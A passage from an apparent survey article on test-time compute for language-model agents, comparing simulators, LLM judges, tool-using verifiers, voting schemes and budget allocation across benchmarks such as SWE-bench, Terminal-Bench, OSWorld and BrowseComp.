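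For instance, it might predict the result of a refund request by reading the customer's record, then the account named there, then the policy for that account. It can also run short programs, so when an action replaces a word in a long document, it can predict the new text exactly. Separate calls to the model make each prediction and can also judge a finished attempt. These calls return only their results, which keeps the simulation's history short.

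Looking things up one at a time can save a great deal of reading. Suppose the relevant fact is D lookups away and each item could point to any of K others. A simulator that reads as it goes needs at most D + 1 reads. One that has to choose all its reads in advance needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) · K^D

reads, where δ is the error rate it may have and β is the size of the fact in bits. With three lookups, ten possibilities at each, δ = 0.1 and β = 10, that is 4 reads against 800.

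Li and colleagues compared AWM with SIMIA, which predicts each result from a single prompt. The tasks involve customer service, everyday apps and office files, and the agent works through software commands rather than screenshots. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, some of the success rates were:

| Task set | SIMIA, 1 attempt | SIMIA, best of 16 | AWM, 1 attempt | AWM, best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
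| Airline customer service | 46.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 86.0% |
| Retail customer service | 9.6% | 19.3% | 66.7% | 89.5% |
| AppWorld, hardest level | 2.3% | 8.5% | 33.3% | 63.6% |
| OfficeBench, three apps | 6.2% | 16.1% | 12.5% | 23.2% |

Across all models, task sets and numbers of attempts, AWM averaged 40 points higher than SIMIA. Where the comparison was available, it also averaged 12 points higher than a world model trained for the purpose.

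Much of this advantage does not come from selection. Averaged over all eight task sets with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AWM led by 46 points at 16 attempts, but it already led by 32 points with one attempt, when no selection was possible. False predictions evidently make the attempts themselves worse, because the agent plans its next action around a result that would never have occurred. Better predictions also made extra attempts more valuable, since going from one attempt to 16 added 26 points with AWM and 11 with SIMIA.

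The lookups show the system only as it was before the simulated attempt began, because none of the simulated actions has taken place. If the agent "deletes" a file in step two and lists the folder in step six, the real folder still contains the file, so the simulator has to account for the earlier deletion and leave the file out of the listing.

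## Whether more computation buys a better evaluator

Once a pool of attempts contains a correct one, another attempt may add little, and the same computation could be used to judge the existing attempts more carefully. Whether that helps depends on the kind of judging.

### A finer score from the same model

Most learned judges score an attempt with a whole number, such as 4 out of 5. Two plausible attempts often get the same score, and the search then has to pick one at random. Before a judge writes a number, however, it computes a probability for every number it could write. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to calculate an expected score. Suppose a judge gives attempt A a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and gives attempt B the same scores with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the expected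 scores are 4.6 for A and 4.9 for B.

The full score of an attempt is

R = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | c) · φ(v_g),

where p(v_g | c) is the probability of writing score v_g under criterion c, and φ(v_g) is that score's numerical value. The sums run over C criteria, K repeated judgments and G possible scores. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads two attempts side by side and scores both.

In one task from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the agent has to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In another, it ran the original query on a modified copy of the database, and its new query failed the hidden test. Over 100 trials, a judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected scores on the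 same scale never tied and favored the correct attempt 69 times. With 20 possible scores, they favored it 77 times. If ties are broken by coin flip, the five-point judge would pick correctly 56% of the time, so the finer score adds about 21 percentage points. However, the finer score favored the wrong attempt 23 times, while the five-point judge never did.

Kwok and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on a sample of 200 Terminal-Bench attempts as they increased each part of the formula:

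| What increases | Pairwise accuracy before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fineness of the score (G from 1 to 20) | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated judgments (K from 1 to 16) | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria (one to three) | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria are whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs contain errors. Because the gains overlap, the lowest and highest results in the table are only about five points apart.

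Finer scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. Repeated scoring takes much more, and can be a poor substitute for a stronger judge. Kwok and colleagues couldn't get GPT-5.5's probabilities, so they had it write an analysis of each pair and gave that analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored the attempts. One Gemini pass with the analysis reached 80.1%, compared with 77.5% for 16 passes without it.

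### Avoiding most of the comparisons

Comparing every pair of 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with a tournament. They arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, so a judge's preference for one position cancels out on average. The *k* attempts with the best results become *pivots*. They then compare each remaining attempt with every pivot, and the pivots with each other.

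Comparisons award fractions of a win. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, attempt *i* receives

1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

of a win against attempt *j*, and *j* receives the rest. The system submits the attempt with the highest average. This takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 74 for 20 attempts and three pivots.

The results below are for 20 attempts at each of the 89 tasks, with a weaker agent setup than in the main experiment:

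| Method | Comparisons, all tasks | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 0 | 52.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

One pivot gives about nine-tenths of the gain with a fifth of the comparisons. An older pairwise method, V1, reached 64.6% with 1,400 comparisons. The first comparisons therefore improve results a lot, and later ones hardly at all. Even one comparison takes considerable computation, since the default settings use three criteria and eight repeats, or 24 judgments per pair.

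The main experiment used five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, a stronger agent. Selection raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%, while an oracle would have reached 92.1%. Selection therefore closed 38% of the gap, but the gain amounts to about three tasks and could be due to chance. Kwok and colleagues also report an oracle result of 98.9%, but that figure pools attempts by all the agents on the benchmark's leaderboard, so it is not the ceiling for the five attempts their verifier ranked.

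On SWE-bench Verified, the pool held one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The verifier's picks resolved 78.2% of issues, against an average of 76.1% for the three models and 84.4% for an oracle. Always submitting the Opus attempt, which requires no verifier, would have resolved 76.8%, only seven fewer of the 500 issues than the verifier's picks.

### When asking again does not help

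Averaging a judge's scores removes random noise but not a consistent bias. Using different models as judges should help more, provided they make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different the mistakes are. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The majority opinion of 100 human annotators served as the truth. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly

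k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

These were short language questions, many of which Kohli chose because people disagreed about them. Nine judges can all be "wrong" on such a question because the official answer is debatable, so the correlation may be lower on tasks with a clear result. However, a separate test on pairs of chatbot answers also gave the equivalent of about two independent judges.

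For judges that accept or reject, Iyengar derives the exact condition under which more calls do harm. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong attempts that a majority of *k* calls accepts. The ceiling on selected success is then p·T_k / (p·T_k + (1 − p)·F_k), where p is the agent's solve rate. It depends on the judge only through F_k / T_k, so *k* calls lower it exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

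In other words, voting hurts when it multiplies wrong acceptances by more than it multiplies right ones.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of attempts are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct attempts and never accepts the rest. Of the wrong attempts, 60% are convincing, and the judge accepts these 75% of the time and the others 5% of the time. A single call therefore accepts 90% of correct attempts and 47% of wrong ones, for a ceiling of 56%. A majority vote over very many calls still accepts 90% of correct attempts, but it accepts all the convincing wrong ones and none of the others, so the ceiling falls to 50%.

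If the judge instead accepts each correct attempt 60% of the time, voting raises that rate to 100%. This outweighs the increase in wrong acceptances, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

In the case where voting hurts, the extra calls still provide information, but a majority vote discards it. If the system required 90% approval, it would reject every wrong attempt and keep the same correct ones. This may be why a learned threshold worked for Andrade and colleagues' web judge when majority voting did not. But when correct attempts get only 60% approval, a stricter threshold would reject them before the convincing wrong ones.

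Both cases occur with real judges. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, and treated each call as a call to one of the eight at random:

| Nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling across tasks | about 72% either way | 56.9% to 63.8% |
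| Selected success, 4 attempts | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Selected success, 16 attempts | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +3.3 points |
| Selected success, 64 attempts | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, voting over nine judge calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems and had no useful effect overall, because many of the wrong answers get most of the judges' votes. On GPQA, the typical judge rejects a wrong answer more often than it accepts one, so voting removes errors.

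### Judges that investigate

Repeated calls to a judge all use the same evidence. If a spreadsheet agent saved its work in the wrong file and the screenshots don't show the file name, reading them a hundred more times won't reveal the mistake, but a judge with tools can open the file to check.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 attempts at 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office programs. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state for the judge to inspect. Tools raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gain for GPT-5-mini was 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than two on one kind of database task.

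Tools can partly make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored higher than any of the 13 models without them. GPT-5-mini with tools beat all of those models except Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe judges with tools as consistently ahead.

Allowing the judge more rounds of tool use improved it more reliably than having it reason for longer. Shi and colleagues varied the limit on rounds in four kinds of task, and F1 rose as the limit increased, up to 32 rounds. The first increases helped most. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased F1 to 76.0, but high effort lowered it to 73.8. DeepSeek did no better with its reasoning mode on than off.

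#### Checking a desktop task

Investigation is slow, so a judge should do it only when reading the record isn't enough. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in VAGEN, a judge for desktop and phone tasks. VAGEN starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans because they may contain false claims. If the result is still unclear, VAGEN looks up earlier screenshots. It runs commands or clicks through the programs itself only if those screenshots aren't enough.

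The results below are for attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld, and every judge used the same model. People checked the verdicts because the benchmark's scripts reject some correct attempts. The costs are averages per attempt.

| Judge | Accuracy | Screenshots read | Tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZeroGUI (reads screenshots) | 83.7% | 14.1 | 832 |
| ProRe (always investigates) | 87.3% | 24.2 | 1,923 |
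| VAGEN | 92.9% | 11.9 | 1,218 |

VAGEN is more accurate than ProRe and uses about half as many screenshots. Its precision and true positive rate imply that it accepted about 11% of the wrong attempts, compared with about 25% for ZeroGUI. When Cui and colleagues removed all the tools that act on the computer, VAGEN's accuracy against the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, and it wrote less than half as many tokens.

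Cui and colleagues argue that checking is easier than doing, since the agent completed 55.9% of the tasks while the judge was right about 83.1% of the attempts. But a judge that approved every attempt would be right 55.9% of the time, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The step counts are better evidence, because the judge, VAGEN, took 17.4 steps on average to check an attempt, about 60% of the 28.5 the agent took to make one.

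With checks this long, investigation may not reduce total computation. With VAGEN as the judge, five attempts gave the same success rate as eight attempts with the other judges. If the average step counts hold in this comparison, five attempts with a check each take 5 × (28.5 + 17.4) ≈ 230 steps, and eight attempts take 8 × 28.5 = 228 before any judging. VAGEN reduces the total only if its steps use less computation than the agent's, or if the other judges use a lot.

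#### Checking an answer from the web

The balance is much better when answers are hard to find but easy to recognise. The answer to one question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, is a video game from 1992 whose series meets several odd conditions, one being that its fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but checking a suggested game takes one or two per condition.

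Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, gave the same open model both jobs. GLM-4.5 made an average of 75 tool calls to answer a BrowseComp question and 18 to check an answer. They then compared a majority vote among eight attempts with picking the answer that a checker rated highest. The numbers in brackets are tool calls per question:

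| Accuracy on BrowseComp | Majority vote | One check per answer | Several checks per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 | 30.6% (284) | 39.0% (334) | 42.0% (498) |
| K2 | 10.0% (123) | 18.0% (216) | 19.0% (462) |
| Qwen3-2507 | 16.9% (137) | 20.0% (190) | 21.0% (361) |

As in the tournament, the first round of judging produces most of the improvement. For GLM-4.5, it added 8.4 points with 50 calls, and repeating it added 3 points with another 164. Generating more attempts improved accuracy less per call than either. Going from 16 to 32 attempts raised GLM-4.5's majority vote from 35.7% to 40.8% but took about 560 extra calls.

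The sample has only 100 questions, so one percentage point is one question. The vote among GLM-4.5's eight attempts also scores 30.6% in one comparison by Zeng and colleagues and 35.7% in another, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The large early gain from checking appears with both GLM-4.5 and K2.

On easier questions, checking an answer takes almost as much work as finding one. In GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, K2 made 6.2 calls to solve a task and 5.8 to check one. On another benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, Zeng and colleagues considered solving and checking about equally hard and didn't test the checker.

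### Dividing a budget

Few comparisons charge for judging in money. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, did so for five inexpensive models on maths, programming and agent tasks. For 100 programming problems, each model wrote three programs, and different selection rules then chose among the same programs:

| Selection rule | Correct submissions out of 500 |
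| --- | --- |
| Single attempt, no selection | 419 |
| The model judges its own three programs | 376 |
| The same, but submit the first program if judging fails | 437 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 |

The judge cost more than running the examples and did worse, even though it could also run them. Most of the gap came from calls that returned no usable choice, which one line of code can fix. After the fix, running the examples still led by 16 submissions, and leaving out the judge cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. On maths problems, where no tests were available, the judge with the same fix got 186 of 292 right, while a majority vote got 182 and was 12% to 21% cheaper.

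A stronger generator can be a better use of money than more attempts or a judge. On 60 maths problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% with one attempt, at $0.051 per problem, and 86.7% with three attempts and a judge, at $0.176. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% with one attempt, at $0.103. On the programming problems, DeepSeek was the better model, scoring 99% with one attempt at less than half of Opus's cost.

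Frequent reviews during an attempt made an agent less successful. In AppWorld, where actions change the state of simulated apps, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its own progress every two steps and add its advice to the record. Its success rate fell from 48.7% to 34.4%, and the cost per task rose by half.

A better evaluator doesn't always need more computation when it is used. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a single small network layer that scores all the answers to a maths problem together, using the generator's internal states. It scores 16 answers in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that reads them takes about 130 seconds. With 64 answers, it improved accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines. It needs training problems with known answers and access to the generator's internals. Another method,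 from Qu (2026), *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, mainly checks the intermediate steps where the search is uncertain. It beat best-of-N selection on MATH with 44% fewer evaluator calls.

When a judge call uses as much compute as an attempt, a budget of B attempts covers B / (1 + k) attempts with *k* calls each. A budget of 100 allows 50 attempts with one call each, or 10 attempts with nine. Nine calls on GPQA must therefore make up for having four-fifths fewer attempts than one call would allow. This is a much harder test than the one that showed a 4.8-point gain, which kept the number of attempts fixed.

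Iyengar compared fixed rules with the planning method described earlier for patches. Here the labelled sample, or *pilot*, has 32 attempts at each task. The table gives the average loss compared with the best split in hindsight, over budgets from 16 to 1,024:

| Points lost | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one judge call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Plan from a pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

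One call is nearly ideal on MATH-500, where further calls repeat the same mistakes. On GPQA, the best number of calls is usually between one and nine.

A rule can also fail when the compute budget changes. "Always use the strongest model" is close to ideal with a large budget. But on MATH, one attempt by Llama 3 70B takes about as much compute as eight by the 8B version, so following the rule with a budget of four 8B attempts produces no answer. Three attempts by the 8B model, with a simulated evaluator, reached 36%. Averaged over all budgets, the rule lost about 12 points.

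As with patches, the plan has to allow for judges erring at different rates on easy and hard tasks. When Iyengar ignored this on GPQA, the method predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine calls with 64 attempts, about twice the actual gain of 4.8. With separate measurements for each pilot task, it predicted 4.6.

The losses in the table don't include the resources used by the pilot, and many users have no tasks with known answers to run one on. A pilot also goes out of date when the generator changes, because the judge may accept a stronger agent's mistakes more often. Forecasts of coverage go out of date too, even though they involve no judge. When Iyengar used the 16 oldest of 175 agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified as the pilot, the forecasts were lower than what the newer agents achieved.

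## What limits search when the evaluator is perfect

A better evaluator can only find correct attempts the agent has already made. Even with an oracle as the evaluator, tree search left more than two-thirds of the Bird database questions and more than half of the VisualWebArena tasks unsolved. Several experiments from 2026 show what limits search in such cases.

### How much a choice can gain

Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, give a simple model of what an evaluator adds. Suppose a search generates K branches. With probability α the evaluator finds the best one, and otherwise it picks one of the K at random. If α doesn't depend on how good the branches are, the average gain over a single rollout is

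gain = α · (best return − average return),

where a branch's return is the reward it collects. They call the difference in brackets *dispersion*.

For example, three branches with returns of 2, 5 and 3 average 3.33, so the dispersion is 5 − 3.33 = 1.67. Search gains 1.67 with a perfect evaluator (α = 1) and 1.00 with an evaluator at α = 0.6. If all three branches return 5, or all return 0, the dispersion is zero and search gains nothing even with a perfect evaluator.

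On a task that an agent either completes or fails, the best return averages out to coverage and the average return is the solve rate p. The most that selection can add with N attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N − p. For seven attempts:

| Solve rate | Coverage | Most that selection can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.8% | 5.8 points |
| 10% | 52.2% | 42.2 points |
| 28% | 90.0% | 62.0 points |
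| 90% | nearly 100% | 10.0 points |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 1.0 point |

α is the "share of the gap closed" that we used to compare evaluators of software patches. GLM-5.2's α on the TBLite command-line tasks was (64.6 − 42.0) / (85.0 − 42.0) ≈ 0.53.

Admoni and colleagues tested the model on game-playing programs, not language-model agents. Their main game was Craftax, in which a player gathers materials and tries to survive. At regular intervals, the search made seven copies of the game, played each for 20 steps, and continued from the end of the copy the evaluator selected. The average return was 32.09 without copies and 32.00 when the search picked a copy at random. It was 35.40 when the search picked the copy with the most reward so far, 35.84 when GPT-4o picked from descriptions of the copies, and 36.21 when the program's own value function picked.

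Three very different evaluators did about equally well, although two weaker language models lost up to a third of the gain. At 58.5% of the decisions, all seven copies earned the same reward over the next 20 steps, so choosing among them could not raise the reward over those steps. On an easier setting of the game, where the copies rarely differed, branching three times as often made no difference. These results make simple evaluators look better than they would on most websites, because the game reports rewards as they occur and a website usually doesn't.

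Most of the variation between copies in Craftax came from luck. All seven copies began with the same action 85% of the time, and this variation fell by 69% when every copy got the same random events. The search benefits from that luck because it continues from the chosen copy. A web agent that has to replay its actions on a live site may not get the same result again.

Greater dispersion doesn't always help either. If the three returns in the example change from 2, 5 and 3 to 0, 5 and 0, dispersion doubles but the best return is still 5. Admoni and colleagues tried five ways of making the copies more varied, and all five gave lower returns than the program's ordinary behavior, though none of the individual differences was statistically clear.

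### Search against a proof checker

Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker that accepts only correct proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), agents used Lean on 423 tasks, each of which required a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. A filter rejects answers that leave gaps in the proof or add new assumptions. Some specifications may be wrong, since language models translated 234 of them from other languages. But every accepted program meets its specification as written, so there is no selection gap.

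The hardest set, bignum, has 62 tasks about arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography. The plain agent works in one conversation of up to 50 model calls. It can look up existing theorems or submit an answer, and it gets the checker's error messages back. A run of 50 calls includes far fewer than 50 attempts. GPT-5.4-mini submitted only about two answers per task in its first ten calls.

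Yao compared the plain agent with a tree search directed by a parent agent. The parent gives a subagent advice on proof strategy and runs it for up to ten calls. It then either lets that subagent continue or starts another from the same conversation in a new direction. This is meant to keep the agent from persisting with a bad first idea.

| Bignum tasks solved | 10 calls | 20 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls |
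| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain agent | 12.9% | 12.9% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, tree search | 16.1% | 16.1% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4, plain agent | 19.4% | 32.3% | 67.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.4, tree search | 22.6% | 35.5% | 51.6% | 72.6% |

The plain GPT-5.4 agent solved 42 more tasks with 50 calls than with 10, while the plain GPT-5.4-mini agent solved only three more. Both agents had the same perfect checker and the same limit on calls, so the difference comes from the models.

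Tree search did not help GPT-5.4-mini solve more tasks by the end, and GPT-5.4 solved nine fewer with it. A difference of nine tasks out of 62 is at the edge of what chance could produce, and the early lead of two tasks could easily be chance. Yao argues that hard proofs need long, uninterrupted work, which each decision by the parent may interrupt. Results from an earlier version of the search support this. That version passed on partial proofs without the conversations that produced them, so subagents spent their calls looking up theorems again, and GPT-5.4 solved only 32.3% of bignum.

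The parent's judgment may also be at fault. The checker is perfect on finished proofs, but a language model decides which unfinished attempt to continue, so the tree search is still subject to evaluator error. Yao did not test the two explanations separately. In small trials with the earlier version, neither adding a second model to review the subagents' reports nor having a judge rank their submissions made a clear difference.

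Changes to the agent had much larger effects. Without reasoning, theorem search or a continuous conversation, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the 423 tasks with five submissions. With all three, it solved 60.3% in ten calls and 95.0% in 50. GPT-5.4-mini solved none of the tasks without the three features, but with them it solved 36.6% in ten calls and 57.0% in 50.

### Tasks that nothing solves

Coverage can stop short of 100% even when many different agents attempt the same tasks. Iyengar counted how many of 175 submitted systems resolved each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Sixty-seven issues were each resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems, and 26 of those were resolved by none. A perfect evaluator choosing among all 175 patches for each issue would reach 94.8%. Some of the 26 may have faulty tests of the kind OpenAI found, so a better agent might not resolve them either. The count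 also includes only one attempt per system on each issue, so repeated attempts might resolve a few more.

Adding a second model helps if it succeeds where the first one fails. With a perfect evaluator, Iyengar proves that giving some of model A's N attempts to model B raises coverage exactly when

E[ w · log(1 − p_B) ] < E[ w · log(1 − p_A) ], with w = (1 − p_A)^N.

Here p_A and p_B are the two models' solve rates on a task, and E averages over tasks. The weight w is the chance that A fails all N attempts, so the comparison depends mostly on tasks that A would leave unsolved.

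Suppose model A solves half of its tasks with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01. One possible partner has solve rates of 0.4 and 0.01 on the same two groups, and another has 0.1 on both. With ten attempts per task:

| Attempts | Partner's average solve rate | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten by A | – | 54.7% |
| Five by A, five by the similar partner | 20.5% | 54.7% |
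| Five by A, five by the different partner | 10% | 71.0% |

The different partner is half as accurate as the similar one, but it raises coverage by 16 points because it can solve tasks that A can't.

Real models often fail on the same problems. On 128 MATH problems, the solve rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of those problems both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models added only 1.6 points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures were independent.

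Weak agents may gain little from repeated attempts even when the evaluator is perfect. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage on Terminal-Bench 1.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark. Coverage for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B barely rose between one attempt and 16. The 14B and 32B versions were also still below 35% at 16 attempts.

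Wu and colleagues then trained the same models on about 50,000 successful attempts by a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The 32B model's single-attempt success rate rose from 5.0% to 35.3%, and its coverage with 16 attempts reached about 63%. That is higher than the coverage of Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose gains tapered off after four attempts.

Evaluator quality mattered in training this better agent. Wu and colleagues trained it only on attempts that passed automatically written tests. Agents trained on attempts that GPT-5.1 had approved without running anything did worse at every training set size, from 1,000 to 8,000 attempts.

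### Better candidates or a better filter

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, compared the value of better candidates under evaluators of seven different strengths. Their method trains a model for one target problem at a time. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes practice problems related to the target, each with a reference program that supplies the correct outputs. A second copy learns by solving them. The first copy earns the most reward for problems that the second solves about half the time. Neither copy uses the target problem's tests.

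The targets were 28 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. After training, the model submitted eight programs, a filter screened them, and the score was the share of accepted programs that were correct. The weakest filter accepted everything. Three others rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the last three used the public tests, the private tests, or both. The filter that used both was an oracle, because the same tests determined which programs counted as correct.

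With no filter, training raised the score by 35 points. The gain shrank as filters got stronger and was small with the strongest ones. The trained model scored about the same with every filter, while the untrained model scored much higher with a good one.

The scoring rule explains much of this pattern. Without a filter, the score is the solve rate. The oracle makes the score equal to coverage, because one correct program out of eight earns a full score. If training raises a problem's solve rate from 30% to 60%, the score rises by 30 points without a filter but only from 94% to 99.9% with the oracle.

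Even with a perfect filter, better candidates can help much more on very hard problems. At a solve rate of 1%, eight attempts with a perfect filter give 8% success, and raising the solve rate to 10% would give 57%. But on the nine targets that Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time, the gain from the training was close to zero with every filter, and slightly negative with the strongest ones.

The reported lead with strict filters may also be overstated, because if a filter rejects all eight programs, the trained model keeps its score from an earlier stage of training, while a method with no earlier stages gets zero. Training also takes up to 50 × 48 × 8 = 19,200 practice attempts for each target. Yoshiyama and colleagues chose only targets that the untrained model solved at least once in 512 attempts, so with an oracle, those 512 attempts would have solved all 28 problems without any training.

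### Which part to improve

Developers can decide between a better agent and a better evaluator by measuring coverage and selected success on the same candidates, using a sample of tasks with known results. The selection gap is the loss due to the evaluator, and the difference between coverage and 100% is the loss due to the agent.

With GLM-5.2 as its judge, the Qwen3.5-9B agent needs different fixes on two benchmarks to reduce its losses. The last two rows below show the estimated effect of halving each loss, based on Iyengar's product of coverage and selection.

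| | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| Selected success | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Selected success if the evaluator's loss were halved | 74.8% | 50.1% |
| Selected success if the agent's loss were halved | 70.3% | 61.1% |

A better judge would help more than a better agent on TBLite, but the reverse is true on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The last row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the judge would do as well on the newly solvable tasks. Those tasks would often have only one or two correct attempts, which are harder to pick out.

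When coverage is low, the remedy depends on how coverage changes with the number of attempts. If it is still rising, more attempts may be enough. If it is flat, as with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the agent needs a stronger model, better tools or more training. Tasks that no attempt solves are also worth checking by hand for faulty tests.

In a tree search, the evaluator can also cause low coverage. Running independent attempts on the same budget helps to show whether it does. If the independent attempts have higher coverage than the tree, as they did in the comparison with the large beam searches on maths problems, the search is probably discarding branches that would have succeeded.
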